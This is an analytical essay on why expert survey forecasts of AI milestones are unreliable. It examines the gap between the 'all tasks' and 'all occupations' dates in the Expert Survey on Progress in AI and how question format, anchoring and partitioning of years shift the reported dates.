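# Why expert forecasts of AI milestones are unreliable, and how the wording of the question shifts the dates

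## How experts are asked for AI dates, and what makes an answer unreliable

A timeline forecast states how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to reach a defined milestone by given dates. Many such forecasts come from surveys of people who work in the field. The longest-running of these surveys, by its organizers' account, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research project AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the 2023 round, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

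The survey calls the milestone about tasks high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the one about occupations full automation of labor (FAOL). For both, respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They were also to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow uptake by employers should not affect either answer. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. Somebody who saw only the 2047 date for HLMI in a newspaper would not know that the question about occupations gave a date beyond the lifetime of most people now alive.

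### A date is one point on a curve

The years 2047 and 2116 are both median dates. Each is the year by which the forecast gives the milestone a 50 percent chance, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. The median is one point on a probability curve that starts near zero and rises over time.

A hypothetical respondent answering the question about tasks in 2023 gives a 10 percent chance by 2032, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. She has put 40 percentage points on the thirteen years between 2032 and 2045 and another 40 on the fifty-five years after that. The last 10 cover everything later than 2100, including never. A colleague whose dates for the same three probabilities are 2043, 2045 and 2047 has the same median but is much more certain about the timing. He would be far more surprised than she would if the milestone had not arrived by 2050.

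Her curve can also be read in the other direction, from years to probabilities. Straight lines between her three points give about 13 percent by 2033, 44 percent by 2043 and 70 percent by 2073. If a survey asked her for the probabilities for those three years, her answers should roughly match these numbers, because they describe the same belief. A survey can test whether real people answer this consistently.

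Real answers spread out just as widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for full automation of labor in the 2016 round were 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and 200 years for 90 percent. An older survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence at around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance at 2075. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against summarizing such results by the 50 percent year. It suggests saying instead that experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) to become feasible by 2048 and likely (80 percent) by 2103. That is sound advice, but people may keep citing a single year because a 55-year range makes a poor headline.

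Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The published date, 2047, is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50 percent, and it may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by where they have published. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published in two venues, and it received 352 and 738 responses. In 2023 it expanded to six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It contacted around 20,000 researchers that year and 2,778 took part. That was a response rate of 15 percent, somewhat lower than in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so adding venues probably had little effect on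 the dates.

The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and got 2,052 responses, or 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Losing nearly a quarter of the responses is slightly awkward, because the FAQ criticizes a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20 percent of completed questionnaires. Removing people who never belonged in the sample is reasonable, but it also means that the invitation list included many people who should not have been on it. The new median dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations.

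With a response rate of 10 or 15 percent, the people who answered may have been unrepresentative. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, paid respondents, sent reminders and kept the invitation vague, giving the topic in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the last page, and the average question got an answer from 96 percent of those who saw it. The FAQ also compares the 15 percent response rate with the 4 percent that O'Donovan and colleagues achieved and the roughly 10 percent that an analysis by Hamilton (2003) would predict for a mailing of this size.

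AI Impacts looked up what it could about the people who did not reply to its 2023 survey. Women took part at about 66 percent of the base rate. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia took part at 84 percent of it, and those who did answer expected HLMI earlier than others. Had they taken part at the base rate, the survey would have produced a somewhat earlier date. These checks are better than most surveys offer, but they rely on public information, such as a researcher's degree, and can't show when the people who didn't reply expected HLMI. The survey's lead author also wrote the FAQ, much of it to defend the answers about human extinction rather than the dates.

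Portfolio reports that the survey's organizers think the 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws. The average may therefore give too little weight to the dates of the people closest to the newest systems.

None of this can explain why tasks and occupations got such different dates, because the people who answered the two questions came from the same pool, with the same biases.

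### What random assignment shows

ESPAI randomly assigns half its respondents to the fixed-years format, which gives them years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and asks for the probability of the milestone by each. The other half get the fixed-probabilities format, which gives them probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and asks for the year in which the milestone reaches each. Each respondent keeps the same format throughout. The survey also randomizes which topics, and which versions of a topic, each person sees, partly to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the question about all occupations.

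Random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except the questions they receive. Each group should contain about the same share of optimists and of roboticists, for example. With several hundred people in each group, chance can produce a small difference in the average date but is very unlikely to produce one of decades. A difference that large must come from what the respondents read. That includes the instructions and whatever came just before the question, as well as the question itself, and random assignment alone can't show which of these caused the difference.

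Comparing the two groups also cannot show what any one person believes. The 2023 dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, fit together badly, but they came from two samples of the same population, each of which saw only one version of the question. Someone asked both questions might notice the conflict and change one date, or might defend both by arguing that a job is more than its tasks. We also can't tell from the gap between the averages whether the wording shifted nearly everyone's answer a little or a minority's by a lot. This hardly matters to a reader who wants to use the published date, since that date describes the group and depends on which version the organizers asked.

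A framing effect occurs when two questions ask for the same thing in different words or formats and get different answers. Psychologists have studied several possible causes. Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their estimate toward it, and the fixed-years format shows respondents three such numbers. Unpacking means naming the parts or cases of a whole before or while asking for a judgment about the whole. The occupations question does something similar, because respondents first estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expect to be among the last. Decomposition is a deliberate technique in which the forecaster estimates the parts of a question separately and combines them by a rule, such as multiplying the chances of several steps that must all succeed.

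### Consistency, agreement and accuracy

Forecasts can be unreliable because they are inconsistent (the same population gives different answers to equivalent questions), because experts disagree with one another, or because they are inaccurate (events turn out differently). Evidence about one of these problems is often presented as evidence about another.

Two different probabilities for the same event cannot both be accurate. Over many comparable events, a forecaster who always says 50 percent and one who always says 20 percent cannot both match how often the events occur. The averaged answers to the question about "all tasks" give a 50 percent chance by 2047. The averaged answers to the question about "all occupations" reach 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent only in 2116, so they put the chance by 2047 somewhere between 10 and 50 percent. If the two questions describe the same event, at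 least one of the published curves is wrong, and the survey gives readers no way to tell which. Whether tasks and occupations describe the same event can be disputed. That is much harder to dispute for the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which ask about an identical milestone and differ only in whether respondents give a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability.

Agreement across different wordings would be weaker evidence about a forecast's reliability than disagreement is. Even if every version of the question had produced 2047, the researchers might all have shared the same mistaken picture of how the technology develops. Stability over time can mislead in a similar way. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, which could have been mistaken for settled knowledge. In the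 next survey, little more than a year later, it was 2047. ChatGPT had come out in between, and forecasts should respond to news, so the jump does not prove that the older date was foolish. But the older date evidently had no very firm basis, despite six years of stability.

Experts disagree more than a single published year suggests. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent and another quarter gave only 30. ESPAI respondents likewise gave a wide range of dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 round's narrower confidence interval around its average curve, compared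 with the 2022 round's, is not a sign of growing consensus. With almost four times as many respondents, they could estimate the average opinion more precisely, but the opinions themselves were as far apart as before.

When experts disagree widely, many of them must be badly wrong, though the average of their guesses can still be close to the truth if their errors cancel out. Close agreement would be only weak evidence that they are right, because people who read the same papers and watch the same product launches can easily make the same mistake.

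The accuracy of these forecasts can be checked only against events, which takes time. The 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by then, that will reveal little about the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. Judging probabilities requires many questions whose forecast dates have passed. ESPAI has some candidates among its questions about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. It counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Accurate dates for these tasks would be encouraging, but they would not guarantee accurate dates for a milestone that covers everything people do.

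Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research but may not be skilled at forecasting, and they say that the predictions should not count as "a reliable guide to objective truth". AI Impacts calls the dates rough estimates and defends collecting them because policymakers already rely on guesses about the future, usually without admitting it. That argument is fair, but a rough estimate is useful only to someone who knows how rough it is. Nobody can yet check the dates predicted for automating all tasks or all occupations, so the most direct way to measure how rough they are is to change the question and see how much the answers change.

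## Survey experiments: all tasks or all occupations

In ESPAI's wording, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore any built-in advantage of being human, to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

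The question about full automation of labor (FAOL), as Grace and colleagues print it, first defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The same two instructions follow, with "occupations" in place of "tasks". The question then defines full automation of labor as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable" and, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task" to the same standard. It omits the assumption about scientific activity.

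Read literally, this wording makes full automation of labor if anything the easier milestone, so a late date for occupations is odd. The definition calls an occupation "the task", as though the words were interchangeable. It also requires only that machines "could be built", which is slightly less demanding than "can accomplish" because nobody need have built the machine yet.

### The dates

Grace and colleagues give the median dates for the first three rounds. The dates for the 2024 round come from a press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The brackets show the number of years from the survey to the median date.

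| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | FAOL (all occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45) | 2136 (120) | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) | 56 |

Other publications give slightly different years. The 2022 survey's date for HLMI was first published as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that year. Grace and colleagues explain in the January 2024 preprint of their paper that small code changes and better data cleaning moved it to 2060. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* puts FAOL 120 years away in its abstract and 122 in its main text, or 2136 and 2138. It also gives 2057 instead of 2061 for HLMI where it compares its result with another survey. These differences hardly matter when the gap is 56 years or more.

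The gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates has narrowed in years since 2022, but not as a ratio. Respondents in 2016 put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI, and by 2024 the ratio was 4.1. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13, but both groups had cut the remaining time by roughly a third, so they were probably reacting to the same news. Over the previous six years, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date stayed where it was, and it is hard to think of any news from that period that should have delayed the automation of occupations but not of tasks.

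The gap also appears at low probabilities. In 2016 the average answer gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within 9 years, but gave FAOL the same chance only after 20. The gap also held across groups that disagreed about the dates. The 2016 survey found one very large difference between groups: respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. For FAOL the two groups gave 104 and 169 years. Both groups therefore put occupations at least seventy years after tasks, which is more than the difference between the groups on either question. By the third round, AI Impacts was introducing the discrepancy with the words "As always".

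### From tasks to occupations

The case for treating the gap as a framing effect is a short argument:

1. An occupation is a task, though a complicated one.
2. HLMI requires machines to do every task.
3. Both questions set the same standard, since machines must work unaided, outperform people and cost less.
4. So in any future in which HLMI has arrived, FAOL has arrived too.

Because of that order, the chance of FAOL by any given year must be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. Someone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047, for example, must give FAOL at least 50 percent by 2047. If every respondent followed this rule, the average of their curves would follow it too. ESPAI assigns the questions at random, so the group asked about occupations should have given the same date as the group asked about tasks, or an earlier one, but in all four rounds it gave a much later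 date.

The forecasts are inconsistent even if HLMI and FAOL are different events. Some tasks may belong to no occupation, and if machines mastered those last, HLMI would come after FAOL. But FAOL should not come after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The respondents nonetheless predicted a later date for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that reaching HLMI "seems to either imply having already achieved FAOL, or suggest being close". They also say that the difference would seem to be a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 paper, called the questions "logically similar", and its supplement lists the occupations question among three ways of eliciting predictions about HLMI. The organizers evidently meant it to measure the same belief.

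The premise most open to dispute is that an occupation is a task. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two "debatable". Someone who runs a small restaurant orders fish, draws up the rota, cooks and answers complaints. A machine might do each of these tasks better if somebody assigned it with clear instructions. But she also decides which tasks can wait on a bad Friday, and she notices that a reliable cook has begun to drink. Nobody assigns her this work, and no list of her tasks would include it. Machines that did every listed task better than she does might still put the restaurant out of business.

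This defence of the answers only partly succeeds. The question covers "every task", including tasks that nobody has specified. Deciding what can wait is a task people can do well or badly, and machines that still do it worse than people have not met the definition. The objection works only if respondents understood "task" more narrowly than the question's wording, as they may well have done. Both dates could then be sincere, but 2047 would be the date for machines that excel at well-specified work, which is much less than most readers take it to mean.

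Even on that reading, respondents would have to expect a very long wait between the two milestones. ESPAI respondents also estimated how likely it is that, if HLMI exists, AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years later. Grace and colleagues report that the median answers in 2023 were 10 percent after two years and 60 percent after thirty. "Vastly better" is a higher bar than "better and more cheaply", so FAOL should come sooner than that. The answers allow for a gap of a few decades, since they leave a 40 percent chance that thirty years will not be enough, but they are hard to reconcile with a gap of 69 years.

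A 2018 survey gives a rough idea of how much longer experts think it would take to combine separate abilities in one system. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked attendees of three AI conferences when narrow systems would collectively do a given share of human work, and when a single broadly capable system would do the same share alone. If combining tasks were the main obstacle, the single system should come much later. For 90 percent of tasks, respondents expected the narrow systems in 25 years and the single system in 32.5. For 99 percent, the median answer was 50 years in both cases. This is helpful but not decisive, because the researchers told respondents that jobs consist of tasks, so their questions left out anything in a job that is not a task.

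Other 2016 data are more favourable to the objection. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks down the forecasts for four single occupations by the region of respondents' undergraduate degree. The forecasts were 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and 31 to 46 for surgeons. For AI researchers, they were 80 years among respondents from Europe, 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. People asked about tasks expected machines to do every task in 45 years. So asking about a single occupation, the respondents' own, was enough to produce a large part of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. Much of the work in that occupation is deciding what to work on. Respondents from Asia gave all occupations 104 years, five fewer than AI researchers alone, which is absurd if taken literally because all occupations include AI research. Noise in small samples could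 produce a difference that small, but the inconsistency is a reason to be wary of dates a century away.

### Other readings of the two questions

The preprint offers further explanations, all consistent with HLMI and FAOL being defined in ways that may make them much the same milestone. It suggests that respondents answered a different question from the one they were asked.

One possible explanation is that only the question about tasks (HLMI) includes the assumption that no major disruption halts research. Respondents who expect a war or some other catastrophe to do so should give a later date for the question about occupations (FAOL), but this effect is much too small to explain the whole gap. Suppose that the two milestones coincide and that a disruption would stop progress permanently. The chance of FAOL by a given year is then at least the chance of no disruption before that year, multiplied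 by the chance of HLMI by that year if no disruption occurs. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, and linear interpolation gives about 15 percent by 2047. To account for the gap, respondents would have to believe that the chance of reaching 2047 without a disruption is no more than 15 divided by 50, or 30 percent.

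Respondents would have to put the chance of a permanent collapse of science within 24 years above two-thirds. The real curve is probably not straight, but even if it stood at 25 percent in 2047, the implied chance of collapse would be at least one half. A disruption that only delayed research would have to be even more likely. A few respondents may hold such views, but it is hard to believe that they are typical of people who publish at machine-learning conferences.

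A simpler possibility is that people read FAOL as adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers. Specialists have made this mistake too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods, says that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question expressly rules out. Respondents who read it the same way would have had good reason to give a late date. Laws, unions and habit can keep people in a job long after a machine could do it for less, and the last few occupations might never be automated.

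The dates for single jobs count somewhat against the idea that respondents overlooked the instruction about feasibility. Under the same instruction, the same people gave truck driving 10 to 13 years in 2016 and retail sales 10 to 20. Those dates were optimistic for when a machine could do the job, but they would have been wildly implausible for when machines would have replaced nearly every driver and shop assistant. So respondents seem to have understood "feasibility" when they dated truck driving, and would have had to forget it a few questions later. They could have done so, since the phrase that suggests mass unemployment comes at the end. I would not call any of the explanations based on careless reading proven, but this is the only one with a documented example.

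Another possible explanation is physical work. A researcher who trains language models may picture something done at a screen when asked about tasks, but think of plumbers when asked about occupations. Grace and colleagues mention this reading based on their experience testing the questions, but the survey's data give it little support. In 2023 respondents expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI. In the FAOL block, respondents also named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and Grace and colleagues sorted the answers by type. The most common were computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39). Surgeons and dentists work with their hands, but builders, mechanics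 and plumbers were not in the top five.

A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites, put an almost identical HLMI question to robotics experts and other AI experts. The roboticists' median date was 2065 and the other experts' was 2061. Roboticists are unlikely to forget that some tasks are physical, so if leaving out physical work had brought the HLMI date forward by half a century, the two groups' medians should have been much further apart.

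Some respondents may also give a later date for occupations because they do not want to accept what full automation implies. Machines that can do every task can also run companies and ministries and replace the respondent, and a question about occupations makes this hard to overlook. Researchers often named jobs in their own field as the last to be automated, which fits this explanation but fits equally well with their knowing better than anyone how hard those jobs are. Their other answers show no special dread of a world without work. Of eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, the fewest respondents rated as extremely concerning the one in which near-full automation leaves people struggling to find meaning. This does not rule out reluctance, however, because people who think full automation is ninety years off have no reason to worry about it in the next thirty.

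Respondents date individual occupations before they date FAOL, and this may also have shifted their answers. Experiments on unpacking can help to judge whether it did. Grace and colleagues endorse none of these explanations. In the October 2025 journal version of their paper, they drop the passage on physical work and adoption. They keep the missing assumption about disruption and the sequence of occupations as possibilities, and say only that participants may think of the two milestones as less closely connected. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports that the organizers still find the size of the gap unclear and think that differences in definition and wording may contribute. ESPAI already assigns questions at random, so eight years is a long time to leave this unresolved. The organizers could give the assumption about disruption to half of the people who date occupations, or tell half of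 those who date tasks to include physical work, to measure how much each change affects the answers.

### The last few percent of the work

Both questions cover everything, and people may not take "every" and "all" equally literally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead asked when AI could do 50, 90 or 99 percent of human tasks at least as well as a typical human. They defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. Respondents gave the number of years until each scenario had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The table shows the median answers and the number of people whose answer amounted to "never".

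| Share of paid tasks | Type of system | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | narrow | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years | 5 |
| 90% | narrow | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 6 |
| 90% | broad | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years | 8 |
| 99% | narrow | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years | 15 |
| 99% | broad | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years | 15 |

Respondents expected narrow systems to take another 25 years to go from 90 to 99 percent of tasks, as long as they expected the first 90 percent to take. The number who answered "never" also rose, from 5 for half of all tasks to 15 for 99 percent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left these answers out of the dates, so including them would make the dates for 99 percent somewhat later. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 45 came from a conference on human-level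 AI, and they expected every scenario sooner than the rest did.

Cutting the share of tasks that machines cannot do from 50 to 10 percent takes 15 years, and cutting it from 10 to 1 percent takes 25, so each tenfold reduction takes between 20 and 25 years. If this pattern continued, machines would be able to do 99.9 percent of tasks in about 75 years and 99.99 percent in about 100. Two intervals are too few to support this extrapolation well, but they show how someone who takes "all" literally can arrive at a date in the next century without being especially pessimistic about AI.

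Seen this way, the HLMI date looks at least as strange as the FAOL date. In 2016 researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Two years later a similar population gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do 99 percent of paid tasks at the level of a typical human by 2068. The samples and averaging methods differ, so the seven-year gap may not mean much, but one would expect the harder milestone to get a date decades later, not an earlier one. Respondents may have read "every task" as something like "nearly every task".

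An older survey suggests that asking about jobs does not by itself produce late dates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* quotes it, "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer was 2040, earlier than any date ESPAI has published for all occupations. But their question covered only most professions and did not require machines to be better or cheaper than people. Their sample also included many people from conferences on general AI, who tend to expect it early.

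ESPAI's FAOL block encourages respondents to read "all" literally, because they have just named an occupation they expect to be among the last. The HLMI question has no similar prompt to think of the hardest task. This difference would explain a good part of the gap, though nobody has tested it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had each respondent date all five scenarios, in ascending order from 50 to 99 percent, so anyone who dated 99 percent earlier than 90 percent could see the mistake. ESPAI's respondents have no such chance to compare their answers. Researchers could ask a few hundred of them both questions, then ask those whose dates conflict to explain why, to find out how many had a reason.

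## Survey experiments: the years, probabilities and examples supplied in the question

ESPAI gets different dates for the same milestone depending on the format of the question. The fixed-years format supplies years and asks for probabilities, while the fixed-probabilities format supplies probabilities and asks for years. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the fixed-years answers put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities answers put it 17 years away.

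### One curve, two ways to ask

Let F(t) be the probability a respondent assigns to HLMI arriving within t years. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate F(10), F(20) and F(40). The HLMI question uses 40 years instead of the usual 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which the organizers kept for consistency. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate the values of t at which F(t) equals 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

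Suppose a respondent thinks the chance that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 20 years, so that F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). If asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, she should answer 29, 50 and 75 percent. If asked how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, she should answer 3, 20 and 66. All six answers lie on the same curve, so either question should give a 50 percent chance at 20 years.

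Three points do not determine a whole curve, however, and the two formats sample different points. An analyst who fits a smooth curve to each set could get slightly different medians even if the person's answers were perfectly consistent. The risk is greatest with the fixed-years format, because when someone gives less than 50 percent by the last year, the analyst has to guess the rest of the curve. Some of the difference between 17 and 34 years could therefore come from the fitting. A survey from 2019 makes it possible to check this by looking at the answers before any curve is fitted.

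### The results from 2016 to 2023

Fixed-probabilities answers have given the earlier date in every survey that compared the formats.

| Survey | Fixed probabilities: years to 50% | Fixed years: years to 50% | How much shorter with fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | – | – | 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | – | 43% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 29 | 46 | 37% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 17 | 34 | 50% |

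The percentages for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions on individual answers, while those for 2022 and 2023 come from the averaged curves, so small differences between rows mean little.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the effect appeared in all the prediction questions in 2016 and in the pilot studies. Its regression predicts the logarithm of each person's median number of years until HLMI. The fixed-probabilities format has a coefficient of −0.34, which multiplies the number of years by about 0.71. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between respondents from Asia and North America was far larger.

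The 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of that round. Between 2022 and 2023 the date moved 12 years closer in both formats, from 29 years away to 17 in one and from 46 to 34 in the other. A change from one round to the next therefore probably reflects a change of opinion, as long as the organizers keep the same mix of formats. But the gap between the formats was 17 years in both rounds, so the choice of format affected the date more than the change in opinion between rounds did, even though ChatGPT came out in that period. If the organizers had used only one format in 2023, they would have published 2040 or 2057 instead of 2047.

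Format also complicates comparisons between surveys. Müller and Bostrom, like Gruetzemacher and colleagues, asked for years at fixed probabilities, which tends to produce earlier dates than asking for probabilities at fixed years. ESPAI averages the two formats. Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey gave a date of 2068 for 99 percent of paid tasks. That date would probably have been later if half of them had been asked for probabilities, so ESPAI's earlier date of 2061 for every task seems even stranger.

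### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed evidence on the two formats. In 2019 the researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors from the previous year's ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Of these, 524 (20 percent) responded, and 289 gave usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, which the researchers defined as the point when machines can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

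In the 2019 survey, some respondents read "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?", then the same question for 20 and 50 years. Others read "How many years from now will HLMI exist with 10% probability?", then the same question for 50% and 90%. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that changes to definitions and wording make much of the 2019 data hard to compare with ESPAI, but this does not affect a comparison between the two 2019 groups.

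The averaged forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2060. In a regression that controlled for region, citations, workplace and several other variables, the fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the number of years. Zhang and colleagues describe the timelines as "57% shorter", which looks like a mistake. The coefficient multiplies the number of years by e^(−0.57), or about 0.57, so the timelines were 43 percent shorter.

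They also ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant under Holm's correction, a stricter test for studies that examine many variables at once. This caution is reasonable, because with so many variables one or two will often look important by chance. I am less worried about this result than I would be about most of the others, since the 2016 survey had already found the same effect and ESPAI has found it twice since.

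The team also went back to the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. They could match 49 of them to their old answers, and each got the original definition of HLMI in the same format as before. These are the raw medians:

| | Answer in 2016 | Answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (27 people)** | | |
| 10% chance | 17 years | 20 years |
| 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| 90% chance | 97 years | 100 years |
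| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | |
| Within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

In 2019 the median answer for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years was 50 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other. Curve-fitting cannot have produced this difference. The groups had only 27 and 22 people, so chance could account for some of it, and only a minority of the 2016 respondents took part again. Still, a few unusual respondents are unlikely to explain a difference of 40 percentage points, since medians are not very sensitive to outliers.

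The format also affected whether these researchers seemed to have changed their minds. Probabilities in the fixed-years group fell by about half between 2016 and 2019, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.03), while the fixed-probabilities group showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86). Someone who saw only the fixed-years answers would have concluded that researchers had become more pessimistic about progress.

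### Anchoring on the supplied years

Anchoring would pull respondents' dates towards the three supplied years. Someone who would otherwise expect HLMI in 10 years should shift to a later date after seeing 20 and 40, while someone who would otherwise expect a milestone in a century should shift to an earlier one.

Anchoring on the supplied years fits the 2023 result, because the fixed-years estimate of 34 years lies within their range. It fits the 2022 result much less well. If researchers who were shown no years believed 29 years, anchoring on 10, 20 and 40 cannot easily have moved the average to 46, which is later than all three. Anchoring should also produce earlier dates for distant milestones in the fixed-years format, but Grace and colleagues describe that format's dates as systematically later.

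Respondents may also anchor on their own previous answer. Both formats start at the low end, one with 10 years and the other with a 10 percent chance. Someone who has just given HLMI a 2 percent chance within 10 years may raise that figure too little for 20 and 40 years, which produces a late median. In the other format, someone who has just answered "17 years" for a 10 percent chance may add too few years for 50 percent, which produces an early median. Both shifts would be in the directions found in the surveys. The 2016 answers in the table roughly show this pattern. The groups nearly agreed about when the chance reaches 10 percent (17 and 20 years) and then diverged.

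This is a conjecture, and the panel's 2019 answers fit it less well, because by then the groups also disagreed about the 10 percent point. A simple test would be to have half the respondents in each format answer in reverse order, starting with 90 percent or 40 years. If anchoring on earlier answers explains the effect, the gap between the formats should shrink or reverse.

### Partition dependence

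Asking about three years also divides the future into four intervals. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen have studied partition dependence, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an equal probability for each interval, which is 25 percent when there are four.

Suppose a respondent thinks a milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, but her answers always fall halfway between her real belief and an equal split of probability across the intervals she is shown. The table shows what she would answer with two different sets of years.

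| Years supplied | Interval | Real belief | Halfway to 25% | Answer she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 50 | 0–10 | 20% | 22.5% | 22.5% by year 10 |
| | 10–20 | 15% | 20% | 42.5% by year 20 |
| | 20–50 | 30% | 27.5% | 70% by year 50 |
| | after 50 or never | 35% | 30% | |
| 1, 5, 10 | 0–1 | 2% | 13.5% | 13.5% by year 1 |
| | 1–5 | 8% | 16.5% | 30% by year 5 |
| | 5–10 | 10% | 17.5% | 47.5% by year 10 |
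| | after 10 or never | 80% | 52.5% | |

The respondent's opinion about the next ten years doesn't change, but she reports a probability of 22.5 percent when year 10 is listed first and 47.5 percent when it is listed last. Linear interpolation between the points puts her real median at 35 years. Her reported median is about 28 years with the first set of years and just over 10 with the second.

ESPAI's 2016 questions about narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and colleagues changed these to 1, 5 and 10 years for their 2019 survey. They found that the averaged dates for 13 of the 18 milestones the surveys shared moved earlier, some by decades. The date for a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034.

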